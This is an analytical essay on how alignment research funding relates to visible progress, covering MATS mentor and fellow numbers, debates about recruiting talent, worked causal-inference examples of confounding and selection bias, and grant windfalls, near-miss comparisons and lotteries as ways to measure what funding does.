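Many alignment researchers start at MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 63 fellows, and 52% of their final presentations featured interpretability. By the winter of 2025 MATS had deliberately reduced interpretability's share and given more places to evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control. The change did not clearly favour checkable work, because results are fairly easy to check in evaluations but not in scalable oversight.

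Newcomers can only choose among the places on offer, which depend on who is available to mentor. For MATS's winter 2025 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and the program supported about 80 fellows with around 40 mentors. At two fellows per mentor, a subfield with ten mentors would train 20 newcomers, while a subfield with one would train two. Some of the 20 would later become mentors. A subfield that became large for any reason could stay large in this way, even if its results were no easier to check than those of other subfields and funders were indifferent to it.

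Roy's model also raises the question of whether alignment subfields need different skills or the same general ability. There is some evidence for each. An internal analysis by MATS found that interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while mentors in control and oversight valued software engineering and soft skills. That suggests newcomers could sort by type of skill, which would leave every subfield with people suited to it. But when mentors later rated their fellows on four qualities, a single factor for overall quality explained 60–70% of the variation, which is consistent with some people simply being better at research.

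MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow gives high marks for everything. Even without this effect, a rating would describe only how well someone did in one place, and Roy's model also depends on how well they would have done elsewhere. MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", so even an organisation that tests its applicants has trouble judging their ability.

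It is less clear which subfields fellows work in after the fellowship. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but this figure is not broken down by subfield. Alumni have founded organisations as different as Apollo Research, which runs evaluations, and Resolution, which works on theory. A 2025 survey drew 123 responses, which MATS describes as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Someone like Wentworth's Alice, who left after making no progress on a hard problem, would be among the least likely to reply.

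### Undergraduates and physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the drift towards easy problems. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited time and money. He describes the members as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and thinks they lack the technical skill to see how to start on the hardest alignment problems.

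Wentworth puts the necessary technical skill at roughly that of a "physics postdoc", a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. He doesn't consider the doctorate itself necessary, since he has only an undergraduate degree. He has tried to train people to this level and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. He would rather recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward work on the hard problems.

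His evidence is mainly personal experience. At ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, he met many people who saw ways to approach the hard problems and were making progress on them. But its attendees had already chosen the subject. Physicists who looked at the same problems and saw no way to approach them would probably have stayed at home, so the conference can't show how well physicists in general would do.

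One reviewer of the post, who gave it minus four points, says that Wentworth is wrong about several verifiable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows. The programme's own figures partly support this. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of fellows were studying for a degree, including doctorates, so undergraduates must have been a minority. The programme has also become very selective, with about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, or roughly 18 for each of its usual 120 places, according to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*.

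These facts do not settle the matter, because Wentworth was describing the student clubs where people first hear about alignment, and a programme that rejects most applicants will end up with a stronger group than the clubs supply. Nor does a degree or admission to a competitive programme show that someone can make progress on a problem no one has solved.

The same reviewer relays a broader objection from Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If alignment is like that, a subfield's progress depends on whether it attracts one or two exceptional people, and the skill of the typical newcomer hardly matters. Headcounts would then be an especially bad guide to talent.

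If Wentworth is right about recruitment, the hard subfields are short of suitable people however newcomers choose between subfields. Money would then matter more than his story of Alice and Bob suggests, because a funder could pay to bring in people from outside. Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians is an attempt to do this. Myers's estimates suggest that persuading many of them to stay in the subject would be expensive.

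### When the hardest problems attract the ablest

Some able people choose a problem because it is hard. Tsimerman and Daniel Murfet of Resolution, who both came from pure mathematics, may be examples. MATS looks for people with "deep mathematical maturity" for its theory track, which includes agent foundations. Researchers with an established reputation also have less need for results that outsiders can check. Jin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prizewinners tended to move to new topics after winning.

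If most of the most able researchers work in the hard-to-check subfields, talent sorting hides differences between subfields instead of exaggerating them. The table shows average output per person for the same 50 able and 50 ordinary researchers, but assumes that the checkable subfield's problems are easier to solve, so everyone produces twice as much there.

| Where the able researchers work | Checkable subfield | Hard-to-check subfield | Apparent advantage of the checkable subfield |
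|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in the checkable subfield, 10 in the other | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 times |
| 25 in each | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 times |
| 10 in the checkable subfield, 40 in the other | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 times |

The true advantage is always two to one, but an observer who ignored talent could estimate it at anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four to one. Sorting by talent also distorts the correlation between visible progress and funding. If the checkable subfields have most of the money, sorting like that in the top row strengthens the correlation, and sorting like that in the bottom row weakens it. Talent could not account for a strong correlation if the most talented people were working in the poorly funded subfields.

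The direction of sorting also affects what a funder should conclude from a lack of results. If agent foundations has had unusually able researchers, its few visible results suggest that its problems are very hard or its progress is hard to see, and more money may not help much. If its researchers have been ordinary, the same record is weaker evidence about the problems, and abler researchers might do well.

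Both kinds of sorting may occur in the same subfield. Work that is hard to check suits people whose reputation is already secure, and it also suits people whose weaknesses would show up elsewhere. A subfield could then contain some of the best researchers and some of the worst, with an average much like any other subfield's, and outsiders would have trouble telling them apart by their current work. Funders therefore have good reason to look at what applicants did before they joined the subfield, as Coefficient Giving seems to have done with Irving and Tsimerman. But that approach overlooks able newcomers who have worked only on problems where nobody can check the results.

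## How large a correlation selection can produce on its own

If funders favour visible results, or researchers gather in areas where results come easily, funding and visible progress can be correlated even if funding has no effect on progress. The equations below show how strong that correlation can be, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real coefficients for alignment.

R stands for a subfield's resources, P for its visible progress and K for its checkability. Each is measured relative to the average across subfields, so R = −1 means one unit less than the average. The noise terms u and v stand for everything else that affects progress or resources, such as luck, and are unrelated to each other.

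An analyst who plots P against R and fits a straight line gets a slope, which is the extra visible progress that tends to accompany one more unit of resources:

slope = covariance of R and P ÷ variance of R

The variance of R is the average of R × R and measures how widely resources differ between subfields. The covariance of R and P is the average of R × P and is positive if subfields with more resources than average tend to show more progress than average.

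### Three worlds with the same slope

In world A, money works. Someone hands out resources at random, and each unit adds 0.4 units of visible progress:

P = 0.4R + u

The covariance of R and P is 0.4 times the variance of R, because resources are assigned at random and so are uncorrelated with the noise. Dividing by the variance of R gives a slope of 0.4, which is the true effect of money.

In world B, checkability is a common cause. It attracts resources and also produces visible progress, but R does not appear in the equation for P, so money does nothing:

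R = 0.8K + v

P = 0.5K + u

Let K have a variance of 1 and v a variance of 0.36. The variance of R is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36 = 1. R and P have only K in common, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the slope is 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4.

In world C, money follows results. Progress is pure luck, and funders respond to it:

P = u

R = 0.5P + v

If u and v each have a variance of 1, the covariance of R and P is 0.5 and the variance of R is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25. The slope is 0.5 ÷ 1.25, which is again 0.4.

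| World | What links money and progress | Slope | Progress from one more unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | money produces progress | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | checkability raises both | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | progress attracts money | 0.4 | 0 |

*Linear Models* (Pearl 2013) describes a shortcut for such calculations that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in 1921. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, multiplies the coefficients along each route between two variables, and adds the products. Every variable must have a variance of 1, and routes on which two arrows point into the same variable don't count. In world B, the only route from R to P goes back to K and then forward to P, so the correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

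More data, even from a million subfields, would not show an analyst which world it came from. Suppose that in world A the resources have a variance of 1.25 and the noise a variance of 0.8. P then has a variance of 1 and a covariance with R of 0.5, as in world C. If the noise follows a bell curve in both worlds, they produce the same distribution of points.

### How strong can the link become?

A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across studies than a slope. The correlation is about 0.45 in world C, and 0.4 in world B if P also has a variance of 1.

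If money and progress are correlated only because both depend on checkability, their correlation equals checkability's correlation with money multiplied by its correlation with progress. In World B, this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Two correlations of 0.5 would produce 0.25, and two of 0.9 would produce 0.81. So checkability alone could explain a correlation of 0.7 between money and progress only if it were closely tied to both, for example with two correlations of about 0.84. That is a demanding requirement, since many other things influence funders.

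Reverse causation alone can produce a correlation as high as 1 between funding and past results, which happens when a funder divides a budget exactly in proportion to those results, regardless of how the money affects later research.

A moderate preference can also produce a sizable correlation. The funder who renewed 80% of projects with visible output and 40% of those without in each round started with 100 of each. Across all 200 projects, the correlation between having visible output and still having a grant is 0.41 after one round and 0.49 after three. Most of it appears in the first round because many projects with visible output also lose their grants in later rounds.

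The correlation between money and progress can look much stronger when whole subfields are compared instead of single projects. Suppose the equations of world B describe individual projects, P has a variance of 1, and each subfield contains 25 equally checkable projects. Averaging within subfields removes most of the luck but keeps the differences in checkability between them. The correlation is therefore about 0.93 among subfields, compared with 0.4 among projects, even though money has no effect on progress at either level.

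### Talent raises the slope further

Able researchers may also prefer checkable subfields. If T is the talent in a subfield, world B becomes:

T = 0.5K + noise

P = 0.5K + 0.5T + u

The equation for resources stays the same, but two routes now connect R and P. The route through checkability alone still contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the route through checkability and talent adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The slope rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though money still has no effect on P.

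The same mechanism made one subfield produce 2.6 units per person and another 1.4 with equal budgets, so measuring progress better would not lower the slope.

Talent can also weaken the link. If the most talented researchers preferred the subfields that are hardest to check, with T = −0.5K + noise, the talent route would contribute −0.2 and the slope would fall to 0.2.

### A funder who helps subfields that lag behind

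Some funders look for neglected work. If they give more to subfields with little visible progress, world C changes sign:

R = −0.5P + v

The covariance is now −0.5 and the variance of R is still 1.25, so the slope is −0.4. An analyst who read this slope as a causal effect would conclude that funding harms research.

Social scientists have faced this problem before. *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* describes how the statistician Yule used regression to argue that welfare caused poverty. But places with more poor people usually pay out more welfare, so the two would tend to rise together even if welfare did not cause poverty.

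A preference for neglected subfields can also hide a real benefit. Suppose funders look at early progress, and each unit of money then adds 0.4 units of later progress:

later progress = early progress + 0.4R

The slope of later progress on money is the true effect plus the slope that the funders' preference creates, or 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Money works as well as in world A, but the analyst finds no connection. If the same funders had favoured subfields that were already ahead, the slope would have been 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, twice the true effect.

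In 2026, Coefficient Giving both rewarded Redwood Research for its record and backed Resolution's work on theory. Without complete spending data, even the direction of the overall bias is uncertain, so a weak correlation would not prove that funding has little effect.

### Can an analyst adjust for checkability?

The usual remedy is to control for other variables, which means comparing subfields that are alike in those respects. Among equally checkable subfields in world B, differences in funding come only from the noise v, which has nothing to do with progress. Pearl gives a formula for the adjusted slope. If r stands for a correlation and every variable has a variance of 1, it is:

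adjusted slope = [r(P,R) − r(P,K) × r(R,K)] ÷ [1 − r(R,K) × r(R,K)]

For world B this gives (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0, the correct answer. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls a variable that removes bias this way a good control.

The same adjustment does not work in world C. Checkability plays no part there, so the slope stays at 0.4 however carefully the analyst controls for it. Even if differences in checkability explained 36% of the variation in progress, the adjusted slope would fall only to about 0.28, because two equally checkable subfields can still have different luck and funders will reward the luckier one.

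Adjustment also works poorly in world B if the analyst can't measure checkability well. Someone would have to rate each subfield, and a single rating for interpretability would cover both claims that researchers can test in days and claims that took them years to assess. Pearl's formula for an imperfect control gives how much of the false slope would remain after adjustment.

| Correlation between the rating and true checkability | Slope left after adjustment | True effect of money |
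|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| no adjustment | 0.40 | 0 |

A checkability rating that had a correlation of 0.7 with actual checkability would be respectable in most surveys, but controlling for it would remove only a quarter of the bias. An analyst who did so and still found a slope of 0.3 might mistake the remaining bias for an effect of funding. Pearl points out that a separate study of the rating's accuracy would allow a correction for the error. Asking several experts to rate the same subfields independently would be an inexpensive first step, although experts who share a misconception would agree with one another and still be wrong.

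### Was the talent hired or already there?

It seems natural to control for talent as well, but this can remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Suppose funders hand out money at random and subfields use it to hire able people:

T = 0.6R + noise

P = 0.2R + 0.5T + u

One more unit of money adds 0.2 units of progress directly, perhaps through computing power, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units through the people it hires, for a total effect of 0.5. Among subfields with equally able staff, however, the slope is only 0.2, because this comparison leaves out the progress that comes from hiring abler people.

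The result can be worse if something the analyst hasn't measured both attracts talent and produces results. For example, a recent discovery may make a problem riper, meaning easier to solve, and able researchers notice. Suppose ripeness and talent each have a variance of 1, and each unit of ripeness adds 0.6 units of talent and 0.5 units of progress. The total effect of money is still 0.5, but controlling for talent now gives a slope of about −0.08, so money looks slightly harmful. If a poor subfield and a rich one have equally able staff, the poor one probably attracted its staff with a riper problem, which also helps it make progress.

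*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that controlling for something the cause itself affects can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although epidemiologists have often assumed that it only makes the effect look smaller. In the paper's simulated data, women with more education had a 2-percentage-point higher risk of breast cancer. Controlling for smoking raised the difference to 13 points, because education also reduced smoking and the adjustment removed that benefit. Funding could have opposing effects in alignment research too, for instance if it paid for computing power but also burdened researchers with reporting.

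Whether to control for talent therefore depends on whether the money attracted the able researchers or they were there for other reasons, and correlations can't show which. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, give an example with three variables and one set of correlations. In the true model, the first variable's indirect effect on the third is only 0.04. Reversing one arrow produces a false model that fits the data equally well. Its indirect effect is about 0.65 by their formulas, so choosing the model with the larger indirect effect would be a mistake.

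D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, make the same point with four artificial data sets. In each, the slope between a cause X and an outcome Y is 1, and a third variable Z has a correlation of about 0.7 with X. But the best decision about controlling for Z differs among the data sets.

| Role of Z | Slope without control | Slope with control | True total effect |
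|---|---|---|---|
| Z causes both X and Y | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X causes Z, which causes Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X and Y both cause Z | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Two hidden factors link Z to X and Y | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Controlling for Z helps only in the first row. In the other three, the analyst would have done better to leave the data alone.

Knowing when each variable was measured can help. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues also made versions of the data in which they measured every variable twice. Controlling for the value of Z from before the cause acted gave the right answer in every case except the one with hidden factors, and they describe the strict form of that case as rare in practice. For alignment, this means counting the able researchers who worked in a subfield before a grant arrived, and rating how easily the subfield's results could be checked before the grant, since money can make results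 easier to check.

### Controls that make matters worse

Data on citations, press coverage and prizes are easy to find, but all three are poor controls because they are partly consequences of visible progress. If money has a true effect of 0.4 on progress and citations have a correlation of 0.8 with progress, then by Pearl's formula, controlling for citations reduces the slope to 0.16. Subfields with the same number of citations have made roughly the same amount of progress, which leaves little difference in progress for money to explain. Cinelli and colleagues note that if money has no effect and nothing else distorts the comparison, such controls leave the slope at zero, so the analyst can still test whether there is any effect.

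Controlling for something that affects only funding is a less obvious mistake. For example, the founder of one subfield might have happened to share a house with a future donor. The resulting differences in funding would have nothing to do with the quality of the work, so they would help isolate the effect of money. Controlling for the accident removes those differences, so any hidden bias accounts for more of the remaining variation. If the bias was 0.10 and the accident had a correlation of 0.8 with funding, the adjustment would increase the bias to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.28.

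Controlling for every available variable is therefore a poor policy. An analyst has to state assumptions about what causes what before choosing the controls, and others can then dispute those assumptions.

### The subfields that disappeared

Leaving subfields out of a comparison can create a correlation too. Imagine 100 subfields in which money and visible progress are completely unrelated.

| | High visible progress | Low visible progress |
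|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 25 | 25 |
| Poorly funded | 25 | 25 |

Subfields with neither money nor results tend to fade away, so a list made years later may omit all 25 of them. On that list, every poorly funded subfield has high visible progress but only half of the well-funded ones do, so the correlation between funding and visible progress is −0.5 instead of 0.

Subfields with plenty of both funding and progress can disappear for the opposite reason: their methods become so useful that companies adopt them, and people stop thinking of them as alignment research. This may be happening to training on human preferences. If the 25 subfields in the top left corner also drop off the list, the only ones left are well-funded subfields with little progress and poorly funded subfields with a lot of it. The correlation is then −1, and funding would seem to hinder progress even though it had no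 effect.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. If the only subfields omitted were well-funded ones with little visible progress, perhaps because their researchers renamed the work, the correlation would be 0.5.

McElreath (2020) gives an example involving grants in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*. If reviewers favor proposals that are either very newsworthy or very trustworthy, the two qualities can be negatively correlated among funded proposals even though they are uncorrelated among all submissions. Selection can also make an effect appear reversed. In an example from *Utilising structural causal models to improve the study of science* (2024), sharing data increases reproducibility but appears to reduce it when only published work is considered.

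The best recent list of alignment research has gaps of this kind. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb Research compiled its 2025 review, says that the reviewers moved inactive agendas to a "Graveyard" and put agendas without public output that year at the bottom. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links and left out policy and security work. They also split and merged agendas, and designed the categories for that year only. These choices are reasonable for a guide to current work, and the page warns readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence against a paper or researcher. But someone who used only the active agendas to study funding would miss the ones that had died out. They would also have to get funding figures elsewhere, because the review doesn't compile public ones.

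A better list would track every subfield that existed in some earlier year, such as 2018, including those that were later abandoned, merged or became ordinary machine learning. Whoever compiled it would have to decide what counted as a subfield in 2018 without relying on hindsight, which is difficult for anyone who now works in the field.

### Ten subfields are too few

Even with perfect data, alignment has too few subfields for a precise estimate. Suppose an analyst compares ten and finds a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty by converting the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

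z = ½ × ln[(1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5)] = 0.549

On that scale the standard error is 1 ÷ √(10 − 3) = 0.378, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.19 to 1.29. Converting the ends back to correlations gives a range from about −0.19 to 0.86. The data would be compatible with a very strong positive link, no link, or a weak negative one.

| Subfields compared | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 |
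|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 70 | 0.30 to 0.66 |

An analyst would need at least 16 subfields to rule out a correlation of zero. Arb Research's review covers about 70 agendas, but many share researchers, methods and funders. Several of the interpretability agendas probably rose and fell together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases. The calculation also assumes a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, but a single subfield with far more money than the others, such as training on human preferences, could largely determine the result.

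Controlling for other variables makes the shortage of observations worse. Each control uses up roughly one observation, so with checkability and talent included, ten subfields give about as much precision as eight would without controls. The interval also covers only the error due to chance. With a million subfields, World B would give a slope of almost exactly 0.4, but it would still be wrong to read that slope as the effect of money.

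### How much of checkability's effect runs through money?

Money and checkability may both matter. Suppose that

P = 0.2R + 0.5K + u

R = 0.8K + v

with the same variances as in world B. A subfield that is one unit more checkable has 0.5 units more visible progress for reasons unrelated to money. It also attracts 0.8 more units of money, which add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units. The total effect of checkability is 0.66, and about a quarter of it runs through money.

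In this example, regressing progress on funding alone gives a slope of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times the true effect. Controlling accurately for checkability would reduce the slope to 0.2.

The funding explanation is partly right. Money does produce progress, and checkable subfields are ahead partly because they have more of it. But if a donor gave equal funding to two subfields that differed by one unit of checkability, the gap in progress between them would shrink only from 0.66 to 0.50. To close it completely, the donor would have to give the less checkable subfield 2.5 units more than the other (0.5 ÷ 0.2). Since the standard deviation of funding in this example is 1, that would be an extraordinary budget for work whose results outsiders can hardly assess.

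Checkability explains most of the gap here, but money still helps. Part of the direct effect of 0.5 may reflect what outsiders notice rather than what researchers discover. If so, the gap in real progress is smaller than the equations imply.

The equations also assume that money works equally well everywhere. Pearl notes that linear models require every unit to respond in the same way, which may rule out their use for very different groups. Whether alignment subfields do respond in the same way is largely what the funding and checkability explanations disagree about. An analyst could allow for a difference by letting the effect of money depend on K:

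effect of one more unit of money = 0.2 + 0.15K

The average effect is still 0.2, but a unit of money now adds 0.35 units of visible progress in a subfield where K = 1 and only 0.05 where K = −1. A donor who relied on the average would expect a grant to the less checkable subfield to produce four times as much visible progress as it would.

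## Studies that isolate the effect of funding, and what alignment would need

If funders gave money to subfields at random, any extra progress in the funded ones would be due to the money. Funders rarely do this, so economists who study science look for funding that reached a project or area for reasons unrelated to its promise. If an area that received such funding then produces more than an equally promising area that didn't, the money is the most likely reason.

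### Windfalls at the National Institutes of Health

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied whether grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead companies to patent more medical inventions. They warn that public funders may choose the areas with the most potential for later inventions, in which case funding and patents would be correlated "even if public investments were unproductive". For example, the success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec may have led both the NIH and companies to spend more on cell signalling in cancer, so patents in that area could have risen even if the NIH's money had no effect. The same warning applies to alignment.

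They first compared each area with itself over time. They defined an area as a disease paired with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling. Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, which fell into 14,085 combinations of disease, approach and year.

With that many observations they could use fixed effects, which adjust for everything that a group of observations has in common. One set removed lasting differences between areas, such as the fact that researchers can study the genetics of breast cancer in a variety of animals but can't do so for schizophrenia. Other sets removed anything that affected a whole disease or a whole approach in a given year, such as public alarm about a disease or a new way to sequence DNA. The remaining differences show whether an area produced more patents after years when it received unusually large sums for its disease and its approach.

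An unusually large sum could still reflect promise, as it might have after Gleevec. The second method therefore relies on an oddity in how the NIH ranks applications. A committee of specialists in one approach scores and ranks applications on many diseases. Each NIH institute, which usually covers one disease or part of the body, then funds its own applications in order of their committee ranks until its budget runs out. Azoulay and colleagues call this order a "rank of ranks".

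Under this rule, two areas can get equally good ratings from the committees and still receive different amounts. Suppose three cancer applications using one approach have committee ranks of 3, 9 and 9, and three using another have ranks of 6, 7 and 8, so both sets average 7. If the cancer institute's money runs out after rank 7, the first approach gets one grant and the second gets two.

The researchers defined an area's windfall as the funding it received minus the funding it could expect. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off and assumed that an area could expect half of its applications in that group to succeed. In their example, two areas each have five applications near the cut-off, worth $2 million apiece, so each area can expect $5 million. One area wins two grants and gets $1 million less than expected, while the other wins three and gets $1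 million more. The study compared areas that had the same number of applications near the cut-off, with similar scores and ranks, but different windfalls.

Those windfalls look accidental. An area's windfall in one year was unrelated to its windfalls in the years before and after, and to its funding from applications far from the line. If the extra money had gone to fashionable topics, these amounts would probably have risen together.

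The study counted patents in two ways. The narrower count covers company patents that cite research funded by the area's grants. The broader count includes patents that cite similar research, whoever funded it. If public money merely replaced money that companies would have spent anyway, the narrower count could rise without any increase in the total number of patents. The table shows how many additional patents were associated with $10 million of extra funding.

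| Method | Patents citing the funded research | All related patents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing areas, adjusting only for the year | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed effects | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Windfalls | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer an estimate of 2.7, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. An earlier working paper (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues 2015) put it at 2.3. On either estimate, the funding seems to have produced patents. But if the windfall figure is right, the simple comparison overstates the effect on all related patents by about two-thirds, as one would expect from selection.

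The similarity between the methods' estimates is not very reassuring, because the 2.7 estimate has a standard error of about 1.4. Its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 5.3 and includes every figure in that column. Windfalls avoid more bias than fixed effects do, but they use only a small part of the variation in funding, so their estimates are less precise.

The bias may also be worse in alignment. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that their estimates barely changed when they added more fixed effects because the NIH may be unable to foresee which areas have the most potential. Even if it could, its ranking rule would limit how far it could act on that foresight. For example, the cancer institute can't fund its 20 best applications on cell signalling without first funding the 19 best in every other approach. Coefficient Giving can fund whichever subfield it likes, so a simple comparison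 that works fairly well for the NIH could be badly wrong for alignment.

### Does any alignment funder create windfalls?

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million. The common starting date could help researchers study the effect of funding, but the funder chose the areas because it thought them promising, so if they flourish, the reason may be its judgement as much as its money. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the NIH's own calls for work on particular topics, which are one of the main ways an institute can get around the ranking rule.

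The areas that Coefficient Giving nearly included in its call would be a fairer comparison group than the rest of the field, although the funder presumably had some reason for leaving them out. No list of those areas seems to be public.

The closest equivalent to the NIH rule in AI safety may be the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process (2023). Several recommenders each state how valuable additional money would be to every applicant. An algorithm then has them take turns allocating money according to those valuations. The funders can run many simulations, delegating different amounts to different recommenders.

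A project's grant therefore depends partly on which recommenders have the most money to allocate. An analyst with the valuations could rerun the algorithm with many other divisions of the budget. If a project received $200,000 on average across those runs but $300,000 in reality, its windfall would be $100,000. However, the funders can look at the simulations before they decide how much money each recommender gets to allocate. If they favour a recommender because they like where the money would go, the windfall isn't random. Dividing the budget among the recommenders at random would solve that problem, but the fund would also have to share the valuations with researchers.

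Unexpected funding isn't enough to isolate the effect of money on research. Manifund reports that the fund estimated $2–4 million for the "Freedom Track" of its 2026 round and recommended $31 million. Applicants could hardly have planned for this, but the funders may have recommended so much because they thought the projects were unusually good.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

Economists have also used cut-offs to study individual scientists. In a 2011 paper, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared people who applied for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. Scientists who scored just well enough to win should be much like those who just missed, so a later difference in output is probably due to the grant. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Winning about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase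 of about 7%.

Azoulay and colleagues provide some support for treating scientists near the funding cutoff as comparable. Among applications that narrowly won funding, a better rank was not clearly associated with more publications or patents.

One paper for $1.7 million seems a very poor return. But Jacob and Lefgren thought their estimate was too low, largely because scientists who miss an NIH grant can find money elsewhere. Suppose a grant raises a scientist's output from 5 papers to 10, and 80% of the losers obtain an equal sum from another funder. The losers then average 9 papers (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5), so the comparison finds a gain of one paper although the money produced five:

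measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of losers who find equal money elsewhere)

The measured effect is useful to a single funder that wants to know what would happen without its grant. But it can greatly understate the effect of the whole field having less money.

A recent alignment grant competition had many near misses. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, gave $1 million to projects intended to reduce existential risk from AI. According to Manifund, it received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects, another 58 were endorsed but not funded. Those 58 are a much better comparison group for the funded projects than the 490 that the reviewers did not endorse.

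Some of the necessary data exist. Most of the applications are public, so anyone can see what the unsuccessful applicants planned to do and look for their later work. Under Manifund's published terms for the round, grantees promise quarterly public updates and must report other funding. Rejected applicants have no such duty, so an analyst would need to survey them. The analyst would also need the reviewers' scores, because the endorsed projects that won may have been better than those that lost.

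Funding from other sources could be a bigger problem here than at the NIH. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors give together, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. It closed applications for its first round in August 2026, a month after the grantmaking.ai round ended, and expected to grant about $45 million. Some of the 58 may therefore have waited only briefly for a larger grant.

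The round also provides little evidence about any one subfield. One of the three reviewers, Gavin Leech of Arb Research, was looking for critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas", and grants could fund career changes as well as research. With only 33 winners across so many kinds of work, most subfields would have a few at best.

### Drawing lots

A lottery avoids arguments about whether winners and losers were equally good. In the usual version, which *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* calls a modified lottery, reviewers remove weak or ineligible applications, and the funder then picks at random from the rest until the money runs out.

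The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants this way since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of the council's shortlisted applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won published 5% fewer papers and received 6% more citations than those who lost.

The 95% interval for publications runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of almost 40%, and they do not show that the grants were useless. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive in a summary by HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, and presented the study as a proof of concept.

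The width of that interval gives a rough idea of how large a lottery would have to be. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people, as it normally does, these are the numbers at which a typical interval would just exclude zero:

| True increase in publications | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 7% | about 2,600 |
| 20% | about 350 |
| 50% | about 70 |

A careful researcher would want about twice as many in each case, because a study whose interval is barely narrow enough will miss a real effect half the time.

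The grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed 91 projects, almost the same number as in the New Zealand study. Even if the organisers had picked the winners by lottery, they could have expected to detect an increase only if it exceeded 40%. Testing whether money achieves more in one subfield than in another would be even harder, because it would need hundreds of researchers in each, and agent foundations doesn't have that many.

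BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, does make enough grants. Manifund reports that it had made 1,276 by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. But they averaged only about $7,200, and some went to biosecurity. A grant of that size might pay for a trip or a few weeks of work, and its effect on someone's publications over several years would be hard to detect even among thousands of people. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into the field full-time. A lottery for those grants would be smaller but could measure a more important outcome, whether recipients are still working on the problem three years later.

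No alignment funder seems to have held such a lottery. A funder that doesn't want to leave good projects to chance could fund its clear favourites as usual and draw lots only among applications its reviewers can't confidently rank. The British Academy already does something similar with its Small Research Grants for the humanities and social sciences. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the academy draws lots among those that pass. Clarke's group is working with the academy to study the effects, and the results should interest alignment funders because the value of humanities research, like that of alignment research, is hard to check.

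### What came first, the money or the results

Where funders have not allocated money at random, the timing of funding and results can help show which drives the other. An analyst would record each subfield's funding and results every year and run two tests. The first is whether subfields that received more money went on to produce more than others with the same past results. The second is whether subfields that produced more went on to receive more money than others with the same past funding. Finding only the second relationship would favour reverse causation.

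Neither test is conclusive, because a funder with good foresight pays before the results appear. Results that surprise the funders are more informative, because foresight can't explain a later rise in the subfield's funding.

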